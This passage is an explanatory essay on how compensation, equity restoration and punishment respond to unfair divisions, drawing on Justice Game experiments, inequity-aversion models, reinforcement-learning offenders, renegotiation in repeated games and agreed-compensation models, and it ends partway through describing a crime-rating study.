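# Compensation and punishment as responses to unfairness among learning agents

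## The possible responses to an unfair split

When one party takes more than a fair share, the others can let the division stand, take something away from that party, compensate whoever lost out, or divide the goods again. Psychologists and experimental economists have studied these responses for decades, mostly with human volunteers and small sums of money. For artificial agents that learn from experience, as for people, we can ask which responses leave everyone with a fair share and which lead the one that took too much to take less next time.

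Suppose player A has $10 to divide with player B, keeps $9 and gives B $1. A is the *offender*, the agent that makes the unfair division, and B is the *victim*, the agent that loses by it. Some experiments add a third player, C, an *observer* who is unaffected by the split but may respond to it. The *menu* is the set of responses that the deciding player can choose from.

The Justice Game, a laboratory game, offers unusually many responses to an unfair split. *Fairness violations elicit greater punishment on behalf of another than for oneself* (FeldmanHall, Sokol-Hessner and colleagues, 2014) introduced the game with five responses. Heffner and FeldmanHall (2019) added a sixth, "reject", in *Why we don't always punish*. Their players divided one dollar, and the table scales their payoff rules up to the $10 case.

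| Response | A ends with | B ends with | Total | Gap | A's loss | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept: the split stands | $9 | $1 | $10 | $8 | $0 | $0 |
| Compensate: B rises to A's level | $9 | $9 | $18 | $0 | $0 | $8 |
| Equity: the original sum is halved | $5 | $5 | $10 | $0 | $4 | $4 |
| Punish: A falls to B's level | $1 | $1 | $2 | $0 | $8 | $0 |
| Reverse: the shares change places | $1 | $9 | $10 | $8, in B's favour | $8 | $8 |
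| Reject: both get nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $9 | −$1 |

*Punishment*, in the broad sense, is any response that lowers the offender's payoff, which covers four of the six rows: equity, Punish, reverse and reject. Capitalized "Punish" refers only to the fourth row. *Compensation* raises the victim's payoff without lowering the offender's, so someone other than the offender must pay. *Restitution* is a payment from the offender to the victim. *Equity restoration*, the third row, amounts to restitution of $4, and *proportionate reversal*, the fifth, to restitution of $8.

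Each response costs A more the greedier A's offer was. If A offers B *x* dollars out of $10, Equity costs A 5 − *x* dollars, Punish and Reverse each cost 10 − 2*x*, and Reject costs 10 − *x*. After a 6/4 split, A loses $1 under Equity, $2 under Punish or Reverse, and $6 under Reject. After a 9/1 split, the losses are $4, $8 and $9. The loss under Punish or Reverse always equals the gap A created between the two shares, whereas Reject takes $6 from A even when the offer was only slightly ungenerous.

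Labels vary between papers, so the payoffs are a safer guide than the names. In *Punishing the privileged*, a study in which observers judged selfish offers, "punishment" means reversing the split. In *Neural mechanisms of the mood effects on third‐party responses to injustice*, "compensate" means taking from the richer player and giving to the poorer one until both have the same amount, which is much closer to equity in the table above. Heffner and FeldmanHall call the same response "maximal punishment" in their first experiment and "reverse" in their fourth.

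### Who pays, and what counts as restored

In the "compensate" row, the total rises from $10 to $18 because the experimenter supplies an extra $8. Son, Bhandari and FeldmanHall (2019) used the same option in *Crowdsourcing punishment* and described it as "cost-free". Outside the laboratory, somebody else has to supply the money. Heffner and FeldmanHall point to insurers and to the United States' Office for Victims of Crime, which allocated more than $2 billion to victims in 2016. By contrast, "punish" removes $8 from the game, and nobody receives it.

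In other games, the responder pays. In *An exploration of third parties’ preference for compensation over punishment*, the observer has $50 and watches Mark keep $80 of $100 and give Rick $20. Each dollar the observer spends either adds $3 to Rick's money or removes $3 from Mark's, so closing the $60 gap costs $20 either way. Compensation leaves Mark and Rick with $80 each and the three players with $190 in total, while punishment leaves Mark and Rick with $20 each and a total of $70. A preference for compensation that appears when the experimenter pays could shrink or vanish when the responder pays, and only games like this one can show whether it does.

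The Justice Game also pays the victim and the observer differently for the same choice. The victim, player B, receives $9 from either "compensate" or "reverse", so choosing between them reveals whether B wants player A to lose money. "Accept" and "punish" allow a similar comparison, since B keeps $1 either way. "Compensate" and "equity" do not, because B earns $4 more from "compensate" and a purely greedy victim would choose it. PsyPost's *Compensation and punishment* (2014), a report on the original study, explains that the observer, player C, earned nothing from decisions that determined what A and B received.

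Whether a response repairs the division depends on what "fair" means. If it means only a gap of zero, four responses in the table qualify, but two of them, punish and reject, leave the victim, B, no better off than before, or worse off. If fairness also requires that B receive at least the $5 an even division would have given, only compensate and equity qualify. Reversal gives B more than $5 but creates a new 9/1 split with the roles exchanged.

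Punishment could also be measured against A's gain rather than B's loss. Galak and Chow (2019), in *Compensate a little, but punish a lot*, found that people saw taking away all of a wrongdoer's illegitimate gains as the only appropriate punishment. In the $10 case, A's illegitimate gain is $4, the amount above an even split. Transferring that $4 to B produces equity, while discarding it leaves A with $5 and B with $1, an outcome that is not in the table.

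All of this concerns one division, and whether A divides the next $10 more fairly is a separate question. Punishing A gives A a reason to hesitate before making another unfair split, but it leaves B as poor as before. Compensating B makes up B's loss but takes no money from A. The Justice Game as usually run provides little evidence about A's later conduct. In Heffner and FeldmanHall's first experiment, each round brought a new anonymous partner. A computer had fixed the offers in advance, although the participants did not know it, so there was no real A whose behavior could change.

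Computer scientists who write formal rules for artificial agents draw a closely related distinction. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) lists the parts of a norm identified in earlier work: when it starts to apply, when it stops, what fulfils or violates it, any deadline, the repair, and the punishment. Repair and punishment are separate entries, and the paper's logical model keeps separate records of the states in which an agent has repaired a violation and those in which someone has punished it. In the paper's example, an agent that drops rubbish in a plaza violates a norm and repairs the violation by picking the rubbish up. The violation also activates a second norm, which imposes a fine only if the agent has not cleaned up by a deadline, so the fine backs up the repair and does not replace it. Because the violator does the repairing, the arrangement resembles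 restitution more than compensation.

### Why short menus made punishment look standard

Experiments that offer many ways to respond to an unfair split came fairly late. Much of what economists believed about unfair treatment came from the ultimatum game, in which one player, the proposer, offers a division of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, the money is divided as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people routinely reject unfair ones, as FeldmanHall, Son and Heffner (2018) recount in their review *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action*. Researchers interpreted this as a willingness to give up money to punish the proposer.

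That reading may be right, but the game cannot confirm it, because the responder can choose only the first or last row of the table. A responder who wants A to suffer will reject the $1. So will a responder who would have been content with an even split, and perhaps one who would have asked only to be compensated for the loss, because rejection is the only way to object.

The third-party punishment game adds the observer to the dictator game, which is the ultimatum game without the right to reject. A divides the money and B must accept the split. Dictators give away about 28% on average, according to the same review. The observer then receives some money and may spend part of it to reduce the dictator's payoff. In the version used in *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, the dictator has 10 points, the observer has 5, and each point spent removes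 three from the dictator. After a 9:1 split, an observer who spends 2 points reduces the dictator's payoff to 3, but B still has 1 point and would have 1 however much the observer spent.

That study also ran a "recompensation" game, in which observers could spend points to raise the recipient's payoff. One group of 170 people played the punishment game and a different 170 played the recompensation game, so each person could only choose between one response and keeping their points. Comparing the groups shows how much people will spend on punishing or helping when it is the only response available, but not which they would choose if they could do either.

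FeldmanHall, Sokol-Hessner and colleagues made this complaint more generally, arguing that a "narrow choice set" of punishing or not punishing may hide stronger preferences for other remedies. The Justice Game studies examine what participants chose when they had more options.

Even when observers punish, their sanctions may be too small to be effective. Carpenter and Matthews note in *Norm Enforcement* that many observers in the third-party experiments of the economists Fehr and Fischbacher sanctioned violations, but too lightly to make antisocial behaviour unprofitable. Each experiment had a single observer, so the combined sanctions of several might have been enough.

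Giving participants few options lets an experimenter vary one thing at a time and so study their motives. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* gives participants only one decision, whether to pay £0.10 to reduce another player's money, and changes the circumstances around it. In one game the participant starts with £0.70 and the other player with £0.30, so a theft of £0.20 leaves them equal at £0.50. Anyone who pays to punish at that point cannot be trying to catch up. In another game each penny spent removes only a penny from the thief, so the gap between them stays the same. Such comparisons would be harder to interpret with six options. But the fact that people punish when they can do nothing else does not show that they want to punish.

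The Justice Game gave participants fewer choices at a time than the table suggests. In Heffner and FeldmanHall's fourth experiment, participants saw two of the six options at a time, which makes 15 possible pairs. Three of those pairs include only punish, reverse and reject, so on those rounds participants had to lower A's payoff whether or not they wanted to. Their second experiment came closer to a free choice because a sliding scale let participants set A's and B's payoffs independently, anywhere from zero up to the share that A had kept.

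### Agents that learn

A *learning agent* is one whose behaviour changes with the rewards or events it experiences. People are learning agents, and so are *reinforcement learners*, artificial agents that programmers train by trial and error to raise their total reward. A reinforcement learner's *state* is what it can observe before it acts, its *action* is what it does, its *reward* is the number it receives afterwards, and its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

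Let A be a very simple reinforcement learner that faces the $10 division again and again. The state never varies: there is $10 to divide. A has two actions, an even split and a 9/1 split, and its reward is the money it ends up with. For each action A stores an estimate of what that action earns, and its policy is to take the action with the higher estimate, with an occasional random trial of the other. After every round A corrects the estimate for the action it took:

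new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The bracket contains the *prediction error*, the difference between what A got and what it expected, and the learning rate α determines how much that error changes the estimate. Suppose α is one half and both estimates start at $5. A tries the 9/1 split and B accepts. The reward is 9, the error is +4, and the estimate for 9/1 rises to 7. A tries 9/1 again, and B chooses Punish. The reward is 1, the error is −6, and the estimate drops to 4. A still expects 5 from an even split, so the policy switches to fairness. If B had been able to choose "compensate" in the second round, the estimate would have risen to 8, because compensating the victim leaves A with the same reward of 9 as accepting the unfair split.

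Psychologists also use prediction errors to explain how humans learn social norms, but FeldmanHall, Son and Heffner include scorn, mockery and rejection by peers in the feedback that teaches people what is acceptable. They also describe guilt as a strong motive for making amends. A human A who sees a stranger compensate B might therefore feel ashamed and behave better. Compensating B has no such effect on the artificial A unless its designer builds social feedback into the reward or into what the agent can observe.

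The example has so far treated B as a fixed part of A's surroundings. In a *shared environment*, several agents act, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. If B is also a learner, its responses are actions that earn rewards. Suppose B can accept or reject a split, as in the ultimatum game, and its reward is the money it receives. Rejecting a 9/1 split earns B nothing and accepting it earns $1, so B's estimates will come to favour acceptance and B will reject less and less often. A formed its estimate of the reward for a greedy split while B was still rejecting, so that estimate is now too low. After a few random trials correct it, A goes back to taking $9.

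## What incentive theory predicts for agents that learn

A reinforcement learner that keeps trying every action comes to favour the one with the highest average payoff. Comparing average payoffs therefore gives a first prediction of what player A, the offender, will learn when its unfair splits draw a response often or only occasionally.

Suppose A keeps *k* dollars of the $10, where *k* is more than 5. With probability *q* a given response follows; otherwise the split stands. An even split always earns A $5. The figures below are calculated from the payoff rules of the Justice Game; no experiment has measured them. They assume that A is risk-neutral (it cares only about its average earnings), that sanctions cost nothing to impose, and that nobody sanctions a fair split by mistake.

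| Response | A's average earnings | Unfairness stops paying when | Threshold at 9/1 | Threshold at 6/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensate | *k* | never | none | none |
| Equity | *k* − *q*(*k* − 5) | *q* = 1, where A breaks even | 1 | 1 |
| Punish or Reverse | *k* − 2*q*(*k* − 5) | *q* > 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reject | *k* − *qk* | *q* > 1 − 5/*k* | 0.44 | 0.17 |

Compensation never deters A from an unfair split, and equity does little better. Equity leaves A with $5 at worst, which an even split would have earned anyway, so even a very cautious A has reason to choose the unfair split if there is any chance that B won't restore equity. If B restores equity after half of all 9/1 splits, for example, A averages $7.

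Punish and Reverse take back twice what A gained, so A breaks even on a theft of any size when the chance of facing one of these responses is one in two. A cautious A would stop stealing at a lower chance, since it faces a gamble between $9 and $1.

Rejection costs A six times its gain over an even split when the offer is 6/4, but two and a quarter times its gain when the offer is 9/1. If B rejects 30% of unfair splits whatever their size, A averages $4.20 from 6/4 and $6.30 from 9/1, compared with $5 from an even split, and so learns to avoid 6/4 and offer 9/1. Human responders avoid teaching this by rejecting low offers more often than higher ones, a pattern that Fehr and Schmidt list among the robust facts about the ultimatum game in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*.

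Mistakes also do more damage when B responds by rejecting. Equity, Punish and Reverse change nothing when B applies them to a 5/5 split, because there is no gap to close or reverse, but rejection costs A its $5. If B wrongly rejects one fair split in ten, A averages $4.50 from offering an even split, and B must reject more than half of the 9/1 splits to deter A from offering them.

The thresholds are based on average payoffs, which a learner has to estimate from samples. With a learning rate of one half, a single Punish can lead A to avoid the 9/1 split, even when *q* is far below one half, until a random trial of that split goes unpunished. With a small learning rate, A's estimate stays near the average, so the threshold predicts A's behavior better.

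### The damages multiplier

Economists who study law arrived at the same amounts by asking how much a wrongdoer should pay when courts catch only some wrongdoers. If an injurer causes harm *H* but pays with probability *q*, damages of *H* make its expected payment only *qH*, so damages must be *H*/*q* for the expected payment to equal *H*. Jeremy Bentham set out a version of this rule long before Gary Becker's 1968 article on crime and punishment gave it its modern prominence. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) applied it to American courts in *Punitive Damages*, arguing that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily add punitive damages only when the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability.

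In the $10 game, the harm to B is *k* − 5, the shortfall from an even split. If A always pays, the rule sets the payment at *k* − 5, which produces equity. At *q* = 1/2, it sets the payment at 2(*k* − 5), which exactly reverses the split, so after a 9/1 split A pays B $8. At exactly that probability, A is indifferent between an uneven split and an even one, so the sanction has to come slightly more than half the time for A to prefer the even split.

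Each reversal leaves B with $9, but at *q* = 1/2 B gets $9 half the time and $1 the other half, an average of $5. Over many splits, the reversals therefore make up for the splits that nobody corrected, without overpaying B. Punish costs A the same $8 and deters equally well, but B averages $1.

The rule cannot be applied when A has too little money to pay. At *q* = 1/4, it requires taking $16 from A after a 9/1 split, but A has only $9. When the probability *q* is below 0.44, none of the Justice Game's responses can deter that split, because even Reject takes no more than A's $9.

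### What the victim would choose

So far *q* has been a given number, but it depends on what B wants. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt proposed a formula for *inequity aversion*, a preference that counts both having less than others and having more than others as a cost. For B in a two-player game it reads:

U(B) = x(B) − α × max{x(A) − x(B), 0} − β × max{x(B) − x(A), 0}

Here x(A) and x(B) are the two payoffs, α is the weight on being behind (unrelated to the learning rate), and β is the weight on being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, because people seem to mind being behind more, and that β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a person who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person, since giving it away costs $1 and narrows the gap by $2. Fehr and Schmidt consider β = 1 very implausible, because the person would then throw a dollar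 away just to shrink the lead. They set no upper limit on α.

After a 9/1 split, the formula gives B a utility of 9 from compensate, 9 − 8β from reverse, 5 from equity, 1 from punish and 1 − 8α from accept. If β is above 0 and below 0.5, B prefers the options in that order for every *k*. Rejecting gives B a utility of 0, so B prefers it to accepting when α exceeds 1/8.

Suppose an experiment offers B only compensate and punish, and B picks compensate. This doesn't establish that B was merciful, even though B could have ruined A, because compensate also pays B $8 more. A victim who cares only about money would make the same choice, and so would one with a grudge, unless it values taking a dollar from A more than gaining a dollar itself. Compensate and reverse both pay B $9, so between those two, a B who cares only about money is indifferent, a B with any positive β picks compensate, and a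 B who wants A to lose picks reverse.

Even then, "mercy" may be the wrong word. In the formula, B spares A because B dislikes being ahead, and B would do the same if a computer had made the split. Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out to keep the model tractable. They also ruled out negative values of β, which would describe people who like being ahead, although they said they believed such people exist. The ranking does not cover a victim who wants retribution.

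The formula suits an observer even less well, because it is self-centred: each player compares itself with the others and ignores gaps among them. In the original Justice Game, the observer earns nothing. With three players the formula averages the comparisons, so the observer's discomfort is α/2 times A and B's combined holdings. That comes to α after Punish, 5α after Accept, Equity or Reverse, and 9α after Compensate. The formula therefore predicts that the observer will like Punish best of the five and Compensate least. If real observers want to help victims, they must have some motive that the formula leaves out.

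### How the menu changes the offender's earnings

Suppose that after each unfair split an experimenter draws two of the five options (accept, compensate, equity, punish, reverse) at random, and B takes whichever it ranks higher. Of the ten possible pairs, B chooses compensate in all four that include it, reverse in three, equity in two and punish in one. A therefore ends with *k* in four of the ten pairs, 10 − *k* in four, and $5 in two. Since *k* and 10 − *k* average to 5, A's expected payoff is $5, whatever *k* is.

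Such an offender loses nothing on average by being unfair, even though B lowers its payoff in six rounds out of ten. A learner would get the same average payoff from the greediest split as from the fair one.

Removing compensate leaves six pairs of options. B chooses reverse in three of them, equity in two and punish in one. A's expected payoff after a 9/1 split is then (3 × 1 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 1) ÷ 6, or $2.33. The table also includes the two cases in which B sees every option at once.

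| Options B sees after a 9/1 split | What B picks | A expects |
|---|---|---|
| All five | Compensate | $9.00 |
| Two of the five, at random | The higher-ranked | $5.00 |
| Two of the four without compensate, at random | The higher-ranked | $2.33 |
| All four without compensate | Reverse | $1.00 |

B has the same preferences in every row. Only the list of options changes, yet A's expected earnings range from $9 to $1. Compensate raises A's expected earnings so much because B ranks it first, and that ranking depends on someone else supplying the money.

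Small changes in the assumptions can break the exact tie at $5. If β lies between 0.5 and 1, B prefers equity to reverse and A expects $5.40 from a 9/1 split. If B enjoys being ahead but still minds being behind, B ranks reverse first and A expects $4.20. With reject added as a sixth option, A expects $5 again if B prefers accept to reject, and $4.40 otherwise.

### Why a sanction that pays the victim lasts longer

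If sanctions are no longer free and each costs B $1, then after a 9/1 split B earns $1 by accepting, $8 by reversing and nothing by punishing. A loses $8 under either sanction. A B that learns by trying both sanctions will find that reversing pays $7 more than accepting and punishing pays $1 less, so it will keep reversing and give up punishing. Once B punishes less than half the time, A goes back to taking $9.

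Inequity aversion could keep B punishing. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, α measures how much a player dislikes being behind. A player who is behind will give up $1 if that costs the other player at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is $1.25 when α is 4. Spending $1 to take $8 from A is therefore worthwhile for any α above 1/7. But a reinforcement learner rewarded only for its own money has an α of zero. Its designers would have to add a term for inequity to the reward to change that.

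Bargaining widens the difference between the two sanctions. Suppose again that sanctions are free and that A and B can talk before B responds. If B is about to punish, both will end with $1. A can offer B $1 not to punish, which leaves A with $8 and B with $2, and both prefer that. The threat of punishment therefore does little to deter an offender who expects this deal. If B is about to reverse the split, B will have $9 of the $10, so any deal that is better for A is worse for B.

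*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) analyses how renegotiation affects cooperation over many rounds. One example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator −1. In standard theory, the players keep cooperating because each expects that any defection will lead both to defect forever. But carrying out this threat would give each player 0 per round instead of 2, so the defector can propose returning to cooperation, and the victim would gain by agreeing. Farrell and Maskin therefore require an agreement to be *renegotiation-proof*, meaning that it never calls for a continuation when both players would prefer another continuation in the same agreement.

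Penance meets the requirement. After A defects, A must cooperate for some rounds while B defects, and then both return to cooperating. B earns 3 a round during the penance, more than the usual 2, so B will not agree to cut it short. A accepts −1 a round because refusing, though it earns 0, restarts the penance.

Suppose the penance lasts one round and a payoff in the next round is worth *w* times the same payoff now. By cheating, A gains an extra 1 now but loses 3 in the next round (−1 instead of 2), so A does not benefit from cheating if *w* is at least 1/3. Under the same condition, A prefers completing the penance to refusing it. The threat of defecting for ever has the same cut-off, since A would lose 2 in every later round and the discounted total, 2*w*/(1 − *w*), reaches 1 at *w* = 1/3. So replacing this mutually harmful threat with one that compensates the victim does not weaken deterrence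 here.

van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved the general point. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that is feasible and gives each more than it could secure alone, with punishments that always profit the punisher. Early notes on renegotiation had claimed the opposite about cooperation in this game, as Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, acknowledge in a short reply.

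Agreements are harder to sustain in some other games. For each player who might cheat, Farrell and Maskin's main theorem requires a pair of actions that keeps the cheater below its agreed payoff, even if it cheats again, while giving the other player at least as much as agreed. When two firms compete on price, such pairs are hard to find, because a firm under punishment can always slightly undercut its rival. A full price-fixing agreement then survives renegotiation only if each firm gets at least nearly a third of the profits. In a variant of stone–paper–scissors in which both players lose if they match, no such pairs exist, and repeating the game adds nothing to what a single round would yield. *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) corrects an error in the theorem's proof by making the theorem's conditions slightly stricter.

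Renegotiation is less of a threat if players can also deter proposals to forgive by treating them as offences. Much then depends on how a model describes the bargaining. Under the definition in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, renegotiation-proof outcomes always exist. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) studies repeated games with a second stage in every round where the players can pay each other, so an offender could do penance by paying money instead of accepting a bad round.

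These theorems establish that certain arrangements are stable among players who understand them, but they don't address whether two agents learning by trial and error would ever reach one.

### Penance after honest mistakes

Real agents also harm each other by accident, and simple retaliation handles accidents badly. *Tit-for-tat*, the best-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If both players use it and A defects once by mistake, B defects in the next round, A defects in the round after that, and they keep taking turns defecting. With the payoffs above, each then averages 1 per round instead of the 2 it could have had.

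The economist Robert Sugden proposed a remedy in 1986, now known as *contrite tit-for-tat*. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) sets out the rules. Each player has a *standing*, good or bad. Cooperating puts a player in good standing. Defecting puts it in bad standing, unless it was in good standing and the other player was in bad standing. The strategy is to defect in that case and cooperate in all others.

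Suppose A defects by mistake. A earns 3, B earns −1, and A falls into bad standing. In the next round A cooperates and B defects without losing its good standing, so A earns −1 and B earns 3. Both are now in good standing and cooperate again. The second round works like a reversal, since B gets the advantage that A had in the first. Each player has earned 2 over the two rounds, which is 2 less than it would have earned from steady cooperation.

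Boerlijst and colleagues compare contrite tit-for-tat with *generous tit-for-tat*, which always cooperates after cooperation and sometimes after defection. Both strategies recover from mistakes, but generous tit-for-tat does very poorly in a population of defectors, while contrite tit-for-tat invades such a population as well as ordinary tit-for-tat does. Contrite tit-for-tat is also *evolutionarily stable*, which means roughly that once everyone uses it, a rare newcomer with another strategy cannot spread. However, stability does not single out the cooperative strategy, since Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that a modified tit-for-tat and unconditional defection are both evolutionarily stable when players make mistakes.

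Contrite tit-for-tat is vulnerable to errors in perception. If one contrite player wrongly believes that the other is in bad standing, the two fall into the same run of retaliation as under tit-for-tat. Boerlijst and colleagues describe another strategy, Prudent Pavlov, that withstands errors in both perception and action. Even if it perceives every move correctly, a reinforcement learner whose state contains only the last pair of moves cannot tell a justified defection from a fresh offence, because standing also depends on earlier moves.

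Any sanction that pays the victim also gives the victim a reason to find offences. In the $10 game, B gets $5 from a fair split and $9 from an unfair one if it can reverse the shares, so B gains if A cheats or if B can persuade others that A did. Equity removes this temptation by giving B $5 either way, but it deters A only when it is certain to be applied.

Some evidence suggests that people do something like this. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which chance sometimes changed the players' intended moves. Most of the support that the original analysis had found for the tit-for-tat family went instead to a strategy they call Payback, which is similar to tit-for-tat but can be sustained in equilibrium.

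### Compensation agreed in advance

The players can also agree before they start on what an offender will owe. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, modelled this with evolutionary game theory, in which a population changes because individuals copy those who earn more. Such copying is a kind of learning, but it differs from reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its own estimates.

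In the simplest version of the game, cooperating costs a player *c* and gives its partner a larger benefit *b*. Before play, a *proposer* offers a deal under which both will cooperate, and anyone who accepts and then defects pays the other δ. Setting up the deal costs the proposer ε. If the partner refuses, the two do not play. Two kinds of partner could undermine this arrangement. *Fake committers* accept the deal and then defect. *Commitment free-riders* accept and cooperate but never propose a deal, so they avoid the set-up cost.

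Han and colleagues work out when proposers earn more on average than a rival type in a population split evenly between the two. Proposers earn more than fake committers when the agreed compensation δ exceeds *c* + 3ε/4, and more than free-riders when ε < 2(*b* − *c*)/3. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and ε = 0.4, δ must exceed 1.3 for proposers to earn more than fake committers.

The first condition would require twice the penalty if the money did not go to the victim. Two proposers together earn 2.8 each. A proposer who meets a fake committer earns δ − 1.4, and the fake committer earns 4 − δ; two fake committers earn nothing. Proposers do better if 2.8 + δ − 1.4 is more than 4 − δ, which requires δ to be above 1.3. If the fake committer pays δ but the money is destroyed, 2.8 − 1.4 must exceed 4 − δ, so δ must be above 2.6. The threshold is higher because compensation counts twice in the comparison,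 as the offender's loss and as the victim's gain, while a destroyed fine counts only as the offender's loss. In general, the destroyed fine must exceed 2*c* + 3ε/2.

If a proposer receives the compensation only with probability *p*, Han and colleagues replace δ with *p* × δ. This divides the required compensation by *p*, as the damages multiplier does, so a one-in-two chance of collecting raises it from 1.3 to 2.6. If nobody can enforce payment, the agreement is worth nothing. *Words are not Wind* (2023) gives this dependence on enforcement as the drawback of agreed compensation.

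The commitment free-riders are an instance of *second-order free-riding*, since they benefit from the order that punishers maintain without helping to punish. In the ordinary version, some members of a group cooperate and give up part of their payoff to punish defectors, while others cooperate but don't punish. The second type gets the same protection and keeps more of its payoff, so more members copy it until too few punishers remain and defection becomes profitable again. Compensation weakens the problem, because a victim who collects it recovers some or all of what they gave up to act. It does not remove the problem, because somebody still has to supply the resources for the arrangement that makes collection possible.

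When Han and colleagues let proposers insist on sharing the set-up cost, the tolerable cost triples to 2(*b* − *c*) and the compensation needed falls to *c* + ε/4. They also compared their original proposers with players who make no agreement but punish at a cost to themselves. When the cost of acting was very low (ε of about 0.05), punishment needed a penalty of about 14 to match the cooperation that agreements produced. At higher costs, punishment did better than agreements with no cost-sharing, because punishers also punish free-riders whom proposers leave alone.

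### Paying to keep the agreement alive

In a long relationship, a single breach may be a mistake, and collecting the full penalty can end a profitable agreement. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, extended the model to repeated games among 100 individuals who sometimes do the opposite of what they intend. Without apologies, the most successful individuals were mostly proposers who cooperated until someone broke the deal, then always defected. The researchers then let a defector apologise and continue the deal by paying the other player an amount γ, which could be smaller or larger than the amount δ due for breaking the deal.

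Apology raised cooperation most when the apology payment, γ, was above the cost of cooperating, *c*, and below δ. When γ was smaller than *c*, individuals who defected deliberately and apologised every time took over, because defecting saved them more than apologising cost. Cooperation then fell below the level without apologies. When γ was too high, individuals stopped apologising and returned to revenge.

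In this model, an apology is a form of restitution, but costly payment may not be the only thing that makes an apology work. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* reviews and extends models of guilt in which an apology can succeed because it is costly, because it cannot be faked, or because of some combination of the two. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* reports that apologies, especially costly ones, are uncommon in its authors' own models between players without a prior commitment. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) have since given language models the same option of apologising with compensation.

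An apology payment large enough to deter an offence may not fully compensate the victim. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, a defector saves 1 and its partner misses out on 4. A payment of 1.5 makes deliberate defection unprofitable but leaves the victim 2.5 worse off than if the defector had kept its word. The payment needed to deter the offender differs from the payment needed to compensate the victim when an offence destroys value as well as moving it. In the $10 game the two are equal, because every dollar that A takes above an even split is a dollar that B loses.

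## What people choose in the Justice Game

Human victims mostly choose as the inequity-averse player B in the earlier calculations would. FeldmanHall, Sokol-Hessner and colleagues found in the original Justice Game experiments of 2014 that when someone else pays for compensation, victims take it and leave A's money alone. Participants saw two of the five options at a time, which makes ten possible pairs, and player A did not know which pair would come up. If A had expected B to have the compensate option, A could have kept $9 believing B would lose nothing, so hiding the pair rules out that innocent explanation for a low offer. Victims preferred compensation even though punishing A was free. When participants decided for another victim, their preference shifted to the harshest option.

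The first experiment had more than 100 participants, according to Pursuit's *Cross me, and I'll get even*. Science News' *Rip-off victims prefer compensation to retribution* reports that observers were especially quick to punish, while victims took slightly longer to respond. In Scientific American, the researchers compared the observers to juries. If juries differ from victims in this way, courts may be imposing punishments that the victims would not have chosen.

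The effects were small, however. When Heffner and FeldmanHall planned their own studies, they took effect sizes of 0.28 for the preference for compensation over punishment and 0.26 for third-party punishment from the 2014 data. These are values of Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Effects of this size can easily fail to reappear when the procedure changes.

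### How much compensation replaces a reversal

Heffner and FeldmanHall ran five experiments with a total of 1,010 participants. In the first, they tested how much compensation it takes before victims stop punishing. They recruited 150 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant played 40 rounds as the victim and the same 40 as an observer.

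In half of the rounds, the participant chose between a reversal and some amount of compensation. After a 90/10 split of one dollar, the reversal cut A to 10 cents and raised B to 90. Compensation left A with 90 cents and gave B between 10 and 90. When compensation was low, victims preferred the reversal. Each extra ten cents of compensation multiplied the odds of choosing the reversal by 0.40, and the share who chose it fell by almost 50 percentage points between the lowest and the highest compensation. At 90 cents, the reversal was no longer the preferred option. Self-interest could explain much of this pattern, since a victim who chose 50 cents of compensation over the reversal gave up 40 cents to spare A.

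The other rounds avoid that difficulty because B received 90 cents either way. B could leave A with 90 cents or cut A to some amount between 80 and 10. Victims mostly left A alone, and the size of the cut made no detectable difference to their choices. If they had wanted a penalty that fitted the offence, they should have chosen some cuts more often than others. However, the statistical model could detect only a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a preference for a medium-sized cut.

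Participants were less merciful in the second experiment. Another 200 people set A's and B's payoffs with separate sliders, so after a 90/10 split they could have given both players 90 cents. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts this choice for any B who has even a slight dislike of being ahead. Participants instead left A with about 50 cents, whatever A had first kept. The regression coefficients imply that after a 90/10 split A ended with about 48 cents and B with about 66. The average participant therefore took about 42 cents from A, though no rule required it, and left unclaimed 24 cents that B could have had.

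Heffner and FeldmanHall emphasise that compensation grew faster with unfairness than punishment did. For each extra ten cents that A kept, participants gave themselves about 15 cents more and took about 9 cents more from A. But participants kept the compensation themselves, so its faster growth need not reflect a view about justice. The average of 50 cents for A may also combine two groups, one that left A's money alone and another that took nearly all of it. Even so, judging by their slider settings, many victims who would not choose a punishment from a pair of options still seem to think A should end up with roughly an even share.

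### From unfair splits to crimes

Losing 40 cents of a fair share is a minor wrong, but Heffner and FeldmanHall's third experiment also covered serious ones. They wrote 29 short descriptions of crimes, from disorderly conduct to murder, based on examples in an FBI handbook. The 271 participants read them as either the victim or an observer and rated how severe each crime was, how much compensation the victim should get and how much punishment the perpetrator deserved, all on scales from −50 to 50.

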